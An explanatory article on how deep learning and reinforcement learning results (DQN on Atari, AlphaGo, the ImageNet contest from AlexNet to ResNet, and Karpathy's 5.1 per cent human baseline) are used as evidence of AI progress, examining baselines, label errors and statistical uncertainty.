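# Deep learning's and reinforcement learning's commercial success, and superhuman results in image recognition and Go, as evidence of AI progress

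## Deep learning, reinforcement learning and the argument from their successes

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights on examples so that they produce the wanted outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers had worked on both for decades before the results that made them famous. Between 2012 and 2017, neural networks achieved a lower error rate than a published human one in the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs from DeepMind, a Google-owned company in London, beat the best human players of the board game Go, and technology companies put deep learning into products with billions of users. Many people have since cited these results as evidence that AI capabilities advance fast, and faster than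 experts expect.

### Neural networks and supervised training

A neural network is a long formula that turns numbers into other numbers. For example, it can turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the non-linear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. For images, engineers often use convolutional networks, in which a layer slides one small grid of weights (a filter) across the whole picture, so that an edge or a corner produces the same response wherever it appears.

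A network starts with random weights, and its first outputs are worthless. In supervised training, developers collect examples for which they already know the right answer and define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

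new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η is the step size. Using every example for each step would take too long, so the program draws a small random batch each time, which makes the descent "stochastic". Developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training, because a network can also lower its loss by memorising the training examples.

### Learning from reward: the Atari agent

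In RL, a system, usually called an agent, learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. At each step, the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which may be zero for long stretches. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so with γ at 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

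*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) combined this framework with deep learning. Its program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a games console popular around 1980. The state was the picture on the screen, the actions were the positions of the joystick and its button, and the reward was the change in the score. The researchers gave DQN neither the rules nor a list of the objects on the screen.

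DQN estimates a quantity written Q(s, a): the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates would satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the state that follows, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. An action is worth what it earns at once plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. Once the estimates are good, the policy comes for free, as the agent only has to take the action with the highest Q.

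To train the network, the program plays, computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimates, and uses the result as the target for the left-hand side. Gradient descent then reduces the squared difference between the two. Unlike the fixed targets of supervised training, these targets change whenever the network's weights do, and earlier researchers had shown that such training can diverge. Successive screens are also very similar, and the agent's experience changes as its play changes. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by using "experience replay", in which the program stored the latest million steps and trained on random batches of 32, so that each update mixed old and new situations. To make the agent explore, they had it act at random at first and lowered the share of random actions to 10 per cent over the first million frames.

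The network was small, with roughly 680,000 weights. It took in the last four screens, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, passed them through two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, and output one Q estimate for each possible action. The team trained a separate network for each of seven games, using the same design and settings except in Space Invaders. DQN normally received only every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so for that game it received every third.

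The table gives the average scores. Its last column uses a scale DeepMind adopted two years later, which sets random play at 0 per cent and the human player's score at 100.

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
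| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results at the bottom of the table to the need for long-term strategy. In 2015 DeepMind published a larger test in *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's level in over half of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would destroy the wall from behind. Performance fell sharply when the team switched off experience replay. A few Atari games stayed difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, dates success across a set of 57 games to a 2020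 paper.

### Go, its ranks and the Elo formula

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once they are on the board. A player captures an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying the last empty point next to it. No move may restore the previous position. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, the winner is the player whose stones occupy and surround more points. Black moves first, so White receives compensation (*komi*), usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point prevents a draw.

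Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 *kyu* for beginners down to 1 *kyu*, then up from 1 to 7 *dan*. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 *dan*. Between amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player has on the board at the start, so a 3-*dan* who gives a 1-*dan* two stones should win about half the games. Professional grades are much closer together, with two or three stones at most separating 1 *dan* from 9 *dan*. Because the scale stops at 9, the best players in the world are well above an ordinary 9-*dan*.

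Programs that won at chess looked ahead through many sequences of moves, stopped at a certain depth and scored the resulting positions with a formula. Neither the search nor the scoring worked well in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves a turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10^124 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. No program can search them all in either game, but a chess program can stop early because adding up each side's remaining pieces gives a fair first estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may depend on much later moves. According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's web page on its program of that name, the strongest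 earlier Go programs had reached only amateur level after decades of work.

Ranks are too coarse for comparing programs, and researchers therefore mostly use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. After each game, the player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores. Only differences in rating matter, and they are reliable only among players who regularly meet the same opponents. Separate scales can diverge widely, as in Go, where a lead of one rank near 1 *kyu* predicts a win rate of 71 per cent in the European federation's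 system and 83 per cent in the American one.

### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task if it beats the best human result measured on that task under stated conditions. Being superhuman at one task does not imply being superhuman at others. The human baseline is the human score used for the comparison, together with how it was obtained. Much of the dispute over the results of these years is about these baselines.

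The Atari results depend heavily on the game. One learning method with one set of settings scored more than five times the human score in Breakout but about a sixteenth of it in Seaquest, so no single verdict would be true of all the Atari games. The results depend as much on which human is used for comparison. Mnih and colleagues claimed only that DQN surpassed "a human expert" on three games. Eight years later, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) credits the same work with "superhuman performance" on three games, which a comparison with one expert cannot establish. Mnih and colleagues also note that their human scores are much higher than those in an earlier Atari study. The same program, playing equally well, could therefore exceed the human score from one study and fall short of the other.

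The expert and DQN also played under different conditions. The expert's figure is a median score after about two hours of playing each game. DQN trained on 10 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is at least 46 hours of play. However, the team made DQN choose a random action 5 per cent of the time during the test, a handicap the expert did not have. Someone interested in the best attainable play may ignore the difference in practice time, but it is decisive for a claim about how quickly machines learn.

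In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions on the day after the announcement. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the result very impressive but pointed out that the world's leading player was considerably stronger than Fan. The win therefore did not show that AlphaGo was superhuman, though Bart Selman, another senior AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now "within reach". Selman ranked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ahead of AlphaGo on absolute performance, because Deep Blue had beaten the world's best human player.

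### The argument from these successes

The case for fast progress has several premises, and they need different kinds of evidence.

**Machines have outperformed people at tasks that experts considered hard.** Image recognition and Go are the standard examples. Francesca Rossi, then an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that Go "was believed to be a harder problem" than chess because it offers many more moves. This premise depends on the human baselines for image recognition and on the Go matches.

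**They did so sooner than expected.** Rossi said that she and her colleagues "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, said that many experts had not expected a program to master Go within the next decade. Google DeepMind claims that AlphaGo defeated a world champion "a decade before experts thought possible". Supporting the premise requires forecasts made beforehand and some idea of how typical they were.

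**The methods are general.** Older chess programs contained much knowledge about chess and were of no use for other tasks. Kumaran and Hassabis presented DQN as the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent that handles many challenging tasks from raw pixels, and hoped for uses in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. Rossi also thought that AlphaGo's combination of learning and search seemed general enough for problems other than games. If this is right, a victory at Go is evidence of progress on many other problems. Some twenty years before DQN appeared in 2013, TD-Gammon had already reached a superhuman level at backgammon through RL and self-play. Early attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case.

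**Profit pays for further progress.** The best-known statement of this premise is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released on 11 January 2015, before AlphaGo. Over 70 researchers had signed it by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The signatories came to include DeepMind's three founders and the deep-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they describe a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a capability leaves the laboratory and becomes economically valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums, and this draws more investment into research. Their examples include speech recognition, image classification and machine translation.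 The cycle works only if better performance brings in revenue, revenue leads to research spending, and that spending improves performance.

People conclude from these premises that capabilities will keep advancing fast, an extrapolation from the past rate. The open letter is more cautious. Its signatories speak of a broad consensus that AI research is "progressing steadily", but the institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), used the phrase "rapid progress".

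In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of the research agenda that accompanied the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argue from a weaker conclusion. They note that researchers disagree widely about the chance of building systems that surpass people in most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, but they need only a "non-negligible" chance to justify a modest investment in safety research. The investment would be justified in the same way as home insurance, which doesn't depend on a fire being likely. They also argue that confident denials have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

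## The ImageNet contest and the networks that won it

The claim that machines outperform people at recognising images comes from one series of test scores. Research teams entered programs in the ImageNet contest each year from 2010 to 2017, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 to 2.25 per cent. Interpreting this fall as evidence requires knowing what the test measured and what the winning teams changed.

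### How the organisers built the data set

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect checked photographs for most of the English nouns in WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "whippet" under "dog", for example. By August 2014 the collection held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The contest used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. In the first year the organisers drew them at random and removed the obscure ones. They replaced 321 in 2011, when a new part of the contest asked programs to draw a box around the object, which is difficult for categories such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and they kept the same list after that.

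To find pictures for a category, the organisers searched for its name and synonyms on several image search engines. They also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the category and voted on whether each picture contained such an object. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from each category, and the organisers used the results to estimate how far they could trust a given pattern of votes. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until it passed a threshold. Harder categories needed more votes, so it might take five workers to confirm a picture of a Burmese cat but far fewer to confirm one of an ordinary cat.

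The workers judged one category at a time, so someone who confirmed that a picture showed a computer mouse did not have to list the keyboard and desk beside it. The contest gave each picture only one correct label. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent.

From 2012 the contest supplied 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 for each category. Teams could compare their own designs on another 50,000 labelled validation images. The final score came from 100,000 test images. After 2010 the organisers kept the test labels secret, so entrants had to send their programs' guesses to a server for scoring.

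### How top-5 error works

For each image, a program names five categories in order of probability. Top-5 error is the share of images whose labelled category is not among the five. Top-1 error counts only the first guess. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network whose top five guesses for a validation photograph labelled "restaurant" were goblet, plate, candle, red wine and dining table. Because "restaurant" is not among them, the image counts as a full error, with no credit for related guesses. If "restaurant" had replaced "dining table" in fifth place, the image would have counted as correct on the top-5 measure but still as wrong on the top-1 measure. There are 50,000 validation images, so each error adds 0.002 percentage points to the error rate.

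Allowing five guesses partly makes up for giving each image only one label. For a photograph labelled "horse cart", the same network's guesses also included the minibus in the picture, which did not count as an error.

### The scores from 2010 to 2017

The figures for 2010 and 2017 come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the others from the teams' own papers. The last column shows the share of the previous row's errors that each new system eliminated.

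| Date | System | Top-5 error | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, without deep learning | 28.2% | – |
| 2012 | Runner-up | 26.2% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% | 42% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 56% |
| February 2015 | Rectifier network (outside the contest) | 4.94% | 26% |
| December 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 28% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% |

The 2010 contest used different test images and some different categories, so its score is not strictly comparable with later ones. But AlexNet's makers trained and tested a version on the 2010 data, and its error rate was 17.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for that year's winner.

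The textbook gives AlexNet an error rate of 16.4 per cent, but AlexNet's makers report 15.3 per cent for the winning entry. The textbook also credits ResNet with first beating the published human error rate of 5.1 per cent, but the rectifier network had done so about ten months earlier. That network did not win a contest; its makers sent its predictions to the test server after the 2014 contest had closed.

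### AlexNet: convolution, rectifiers, dropout and graphics processors

AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, which has 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers are convolutional. In the other three, each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer below. The last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

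Convolution keeps the number of weights manageable. AlexNet takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters across them, four pixels at a time. Each filter covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels and needs 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, which makes 34,848 for the whole layer. The layer has 253,440 outputs, and if each had its own weight for every input, the layer would need about 38 billion weights. Convolution assumes that a pattern looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph, and that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones.

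Rectifiers made training faster. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, whereas the slope of a rectifier is 1 for any positive input. The training program multiplies by this slope when calculating changes to the weights below, so a unit on the flat part of the curve hardly learns. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with rectifiers reached a 25 per cent training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

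The network had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training images, so it could easily have memorised them. The team used two main methods to prevent this. It cut random 224 × 224 patches out of 256 × 256 images and mirrored half of them, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048, although many were nearly identical. It also used dropout, which gives each unit in two of the last three layers a one-half chance of having its output set to zero, chosen afresh for every training image. This stops units from relying on the presence of particular other units. At test time the network used all of these units and halved their outputs to keep the totals comparable. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

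The last factor was hardware. A convolution repeats the same kind of multiplication many times, and graphics processors (GPUs), originally built for video games, carry out these multiplications in parallel. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so Krizhevsky split it between two, which exchanged results only at certain layers, and trained it for five to six days. The split network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a network that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer and fitted on one GPU.

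Convolution, rectifiers and dropout all came from earlier work, but a million labelled photographs and GPUs fast enough to use them had only recently become available. Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The people closest to the work therefore already expected further progress in 2012, which matters when judging whether progress beat expectations.

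### Deeper networks and the problem of vanishing signals

Teams next tried adding layers. By 2014 this had become difficult, because networks with more than about eight convolutional layers often failed to learn at all when their starting weights were small random numbers with a fixed spread. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry that year, had extra classifiers attached to its middle layers, which gave the lower layers a shorter connection to the training signal. Its building block, the "inception" layer, ran several branches of different depth side by side. The VGG team, which came close behind with an error rate of 7.32 per cent, trained a shallower network first and used its weights as starting weights for a deeper one.

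He and colleagues, four researchers at Microsoft, traced the failure to the size of the starting weights. Suppose each unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a random weight that averages zero. The variance of the sum (its average squared distance from zero) is then n × the variance of the weights × the average square of the inputs. The inputs come out of the rectifiers below, which have turned the negative half of the values into zero and so halved the average square. Therefore:

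variance of a layer's sums = ½ × n × variance of the weights × variance of the sums one layer below

The factor ½ × n × (variance of the weights) applies at every layer, so the signal shrinks exponentially with depth if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The factor equals 1 when the weights have a variance of 2/n, or a standard deviation of √(2/n).

For example, if each layer has 3 × 3 filters that read the outputs of 256 filters in the layer below, then n = 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304. A signal that starts with a typical size of 1 changes in size as follows.

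| Standard deviation of starting weights | Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (fixed, as in AlexNet) | 0.34 | 0.00002 | 8 × 10^−15 |
| 0.021 (variance 1/n) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 0.029 (variance 2/n) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.70 | 198 | 7.8 million |

The slopes used in training pass through the layers in the opposite direction and shrink or grow by nearly the same rule. For one ten-layer VGG design, He and colleagues calculated that starting weights of 0.01 would leave the slopes near the bottom at about 1/17,000 of their proper size, so the lower layers would barely change.

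An older rule set the variance of the initial weights at 1/n because its derivation ignored the rectifier. The newer rule set it at 2/n. Both rules worked in a 22-layer network, though the error began to fall sooner with 2/n. In a 30-layer network, training stalled completely with 1/n but succeeded with 2/n. The 30-layer network still had a top-5 error of 16.6 per cent, against 13.3 for a similar network with 14 layers, so the team made its networks for the contest images wider instead of deeper.

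The paper's other invention was a rectifier with a learned slope. For a negative sum y, it outputs a × y instead of zero, and gradient descent adjusts the slope a along with the weights. In the first layer, whose filters mostly detect edges and textures, the slope settled at around 0.6 to 0.7, so the network kept much of the negative signal. Learned slopes improved accuracy modestly, lowering the top-5 error of one large network from 6.51 to 6.28 per cent.

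Using wider networks and averaging their predictions contributed more to the final score. A wider network with learned slopes had an error rate of 5.71 per cent on the validation images. Averaging the predictions of six networks gave an error rate of 4.94 per cent on the test images, which was below the human figure. The largest of the six took three to four weeks to train on eight GPUs.

### ResNet: residual connections

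Later in 2015 the same four researchers found a way to make deeper networks more accurate, which they described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They first showed that a plain 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than a plain 18-layer one, 28.54 against 27.94 per cent. Memorising the training images could not explain this, since the deeper network also did worse on those images. Yet a 34-layer network at least as good as the shallow one must exist, because one could copy the 18 trained layers and have the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent failed to find this solution or anything equally good.

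The remedy was to make "pass it on unchanged" the easy option. A residual block computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F the work of its two or three layers of weights. The "+ x" is a shortcut around those layers. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. If x is 3.0 and the ideal output 3.1, F has to supply only the missing 0.1.

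With shortcuts, the 34-layer network became more accurate than the 18-layer one. Its error fell to 25.03 per cent, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.88. These shortcuts contained no weights, so the networks with and without them were the same size and needed practically the same computation. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the design, which the yearly contest scores cannot do because winning teams changed many things at once.

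Shortcuts also preserve signals. If each plain layer multiplied its input by 0.1, ten layers would leave one ten-billionth of it. With a shortcut around each layer, the factor becomes 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and after ten layers the signal is about 2.6 times its original strength. But Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing signals had held back their plain networks. These networks already used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, and the team confirmed that the slopes did not shrink to almost nothing. Training three times as long did not help. The researchers suspected that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly, and left the cause for later study.

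The contest entry again averaged six networks, with up to 152 layers. The best single network had an error of 4.49 per cent on the validation images, lower than any earlier team's average of several networks on the test images. It also needed fewer operations per image than the 19-layer VGG network, about 11.3 billion against 19.6 billion. But on CIFAR-10, a network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty and still did worse on new images than one with 110, which He and colleagues attributed to memorising the training images.

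### What the falling error rate shows

The gains on this test were real. The training data, categories and test labels stayed the same from AlexNet to ResNet, and the test labels were secret. With 100,000 test images, chance variation in an error rate near 5 per cent is about 0.07 points, far less than the differences between the winners. The gains were also spread across most categories. The rectifier network made fewer errors than the Microsoft team's 2014 entry in 824 categories and more in only 49. The improvements carried over to another task as well. When He and colleagues replaced a VGG network with a ResNet in a program that finds everyday objects in a different set of photographs, COCO, the program's standard score rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

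Whether the series shows a constant pace depends on the measure. In percentage points, the reductions in the error rate shrink from 10.9 for AlexNet to 1.3 for SENet. As shares of the remaining errors, they do not shrink in this way, although the intervals between them are uneven. Because an error rate cannot fall below zero, the reductions in points must eventually get smaller, so their shrinking alone does not show that research was running out of ideas. For the same reason, nobody can extend the series to forecast what computer vision will do next.

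The rectifier network's average error rate also hides large differences between categories. The network made no top-5 errors in 113 categories but missed 49 per cent of the letter openers and 38 per cent of the spotlights. Every contest image belonged to a category on a known list, so a program never had to recognise that none of the categories fitted. Kaiming He and his colleagues warned that their result did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes with common objects.

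### ImageNet after the contest

The contest ended in 2017, but researchers still use its images. They now mostly report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. The best single ResNet of 2015 scored 80.6 per cent. EVA-02, published in 2024, scores 91.3 per cent in tests by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), whose *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes a complete relabelling of the validation images.

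The relabelling was far stricter than the original voting. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related categories, agreeing on definitions before marking every prominent object. They consulted expert-checked wildlife photographs and suggestions from AI models. They traced one photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. Volkov and colleagues conclude that about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, forty times the rate the contest's organisers estimated. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent show none from the list. The new labels are not final, since the annotators were not experts on every species and the AI suggestions may have influenced them.

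The next table gives top-1 accuracy for five of the models in the study, excluding images that show no listed object. The last column covers only images with a single valid label that the old and new annotators agree on.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Undisputed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
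| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

The test no longer separates the best systems, because many of its original labels are wrong. By the study's counts, 4,150 of the 48,114 images used here are mislabelled. A program that always named an object present in the image could therefore score at most about 91.4 per cent on the original labels, and EVA-02 scores almost that. Since EVA-02 also makes real mistakes, it must have reproduced the wrong label on at least about 1,400 images to score this high. Above this level, a higher score on the original labels would partly reflect how well a network had learned the data set's errors.

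GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI that handles text as well as images, scores below the 2015 ResNet on ImageNet's original labels, and well below the specialised networks even on images whose labels are undisputed. Yet it can do many things that those networks cannot, so a system's rank on ImageNet is no longer a guide to how capable it is overall.

Researchers responded to the high scores by building harder tests, often from images that existing networks got wrong. This method also tends to select mislabelled images, because a network's correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have a wrong label, and a network misses 5 per cent of the correctly labelled images and 70 per cent of the others. The resulting test would contain 45 images with correct labels and 70 with wrong ones. In ImageNet-Hard, one of these harder tests, around 40 per cent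 of the labels are wrong, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). Accepting corrected answers raised the best model's accuracy there from 42.5 to 53.0 per cent, so bad labelling accounted for part of the test's apparent difficulty.

By 2026, tests of models that combine language and vision also covered other skills, such as reading text in pictures and answering questions about charts. Volkov and colleagues see the old problem returning in these newer tests. Some again rely on hurried crowd workers, and others take their answers from the same kind of model they are supposed to evaluate.

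## Where the human error rate of 5.1% came from

The human error rate that networks first beat in early 2015 is the score of one man on 1,500 photographs. He was Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford laboratory that organised the ImageNet contest, and he describes taking the test in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014). On his website, he recalls the joke that he is the "reference human for ImageNet". Later accounts often leave him out. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, for example, attributes the figure only to "a trained human".

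### How Karpathy measured it

People make errors on the test even though its labels came from people, because taking the test is harder than labeling the images was. The crowd workers only confirmed or rejected one category at a time, such as Border terrier. Someone taking the test has to find that breed in a list of 1,000 categories that includes more than a hundred other dog breeds.

Karpathy built a web page that displayed a test photograph on the left and the 1,000 categories on the right, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. Related categories, such as motor vehicles, were grouped together, and the user could also search by name. As in the contest, the user chose five categories for each photograph.

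Karpathy considered hiring crowd workers, then students, and finally gathered colleagues from the laboratory who knew the data set well. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but his colleagues still overlooked some and had error rates of up to 13 to 15 per cent. He then did the labelling himself. He practised on 500 validation images and labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took some 25 hours. He recognised many pictures at once but needed several minutes for some of the dogs, birds and monkeys. Another labeller practised on 100 images and labelled 258.

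Russakovsky and colleagues published the results, with GoogLeNet's answers to the same photographs for comparison.

| | Karpathy | Other labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

In September 2014, the 5.1 per cent error rate meant that a human had beaten a network, but only one network and only after long practice. Five months later, the Microsoft team behind the rectifier network reported beating that figure and put "surpassing human-level performance" in the title of its paper.

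### What people and networks got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues also went through the errors by hand. The table gives their approximate counts for the 76 photographs Karpathy missed and the 102 that GoogLeNet missed. A dash means they did not list the cause for GoogLeNet, and some errors fit none of the rows.

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
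| Not thinking of the right category | 18 | – |
| Example pictures too few to show a category's variety | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong label in the data set | 5 | 5 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow of the object | 0 | 6 |

About two thirds of Karpathy's errors (50 of 76) happened because he did not know the categories well enough. For example, he could not name a dog's breed, or he had forgotten that the list contained a suitable word. The other, less practised labeller made nearly half of their errors by overlooking the right category. GoogLeNet seldom had trouble with breeds, but it failed on sunglasses on a standing person, an ant on a stem and photographs with altered colours, all of which people managed easily. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute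 people's advantage on small objects to their use of context, such as inferring that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably part of a quill.

Errors of knowledge are the easiest to reduce by training. In February 2015, after several systems had beaten his score, Karpathy added a note to his post suggesting that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3 per cent, with about 2 per cent as an optimistic limit. The table makes this plausible. If someone who knows animals avoided half of the 28 confusions and also thought of the category in the 18 cases where Karpathy did not, 44 errors would remain, an error rate of 2.9 per cent.

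Nobody had measured such a group, however. The closest evidence comes from 204 photographs that both labellers labelled. At least one labeller was right on all but five of these photographs, which gives the pair an error rate of 2.4 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for GoogLeNet. This calculation is generous to the pair because it allows them up to ten guesses between them without requiring a joint answer. It also depends on only five photographs, two of which Russakovsky and colleagues considered mislabelled.

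### How much 1,500 photographs can show

A different set of 1,500 photographs would have given Karpathy a slightly different score. The usual approximation for the range is

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured error rate and n the number of photographs. With p = 76/1,500 = 0.0507, the square root comes to 0.0057 and the interval runs from about 4.0 to 6.2 per cent.

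The rectifier network's error rate of 4.94 per cent lies well inside this interval. At that rate it would miss 74 photographs out of 1,500, and Karpathy missed 76. If his long-run error rate had been exactly 4.94 per cent, he would still have made 76 or more errors by chance in over four out of ten such samples. The network's score is more precise because it was measured on 100,000 photographs, but the human score is still uncertain. The first claim of a superhuman result on ImageNet therefore rests on a difference too small to distinguish from a tie with these data.

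ResNet's case is stronger. Its error rate of 3.57 per cent corresponds to about 54 misses in 1,500, which is outside the interval and about 2.6 standard errors below the human rate. Karpathy's win over GoogLeNet was also fairly secure. Russakovsky and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 for it, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples. Since both sets concern the same photographs, a sharper test uses only the 118 that one labeller got right and the other got wrong. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to Karpathy would occur only about once in a hundred times.

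All these calculations account for which photographs were chosen, but they can't show how much scores vary between people, because they use one man's answers. Another labeller might have scored 4 per cent or 8 per cent after the same training. Karpathy wrote in his note that "Human accuracy is not a point". He described it as a curve along which errors fall as effort and expertise rise, with his own 5.1 per cent at one place on it and his less patient colleagues' 15 per cent at another.

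### Untrained people

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress, later tested five untrained people on Karpathy's web page for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They got between 11 and 26 per cent of the photographs wrong, with a median of 19 per cent. The group did not choose them at random, and it set no time limit, so the scores depended partly on how long each person was willing to keep scrolling.

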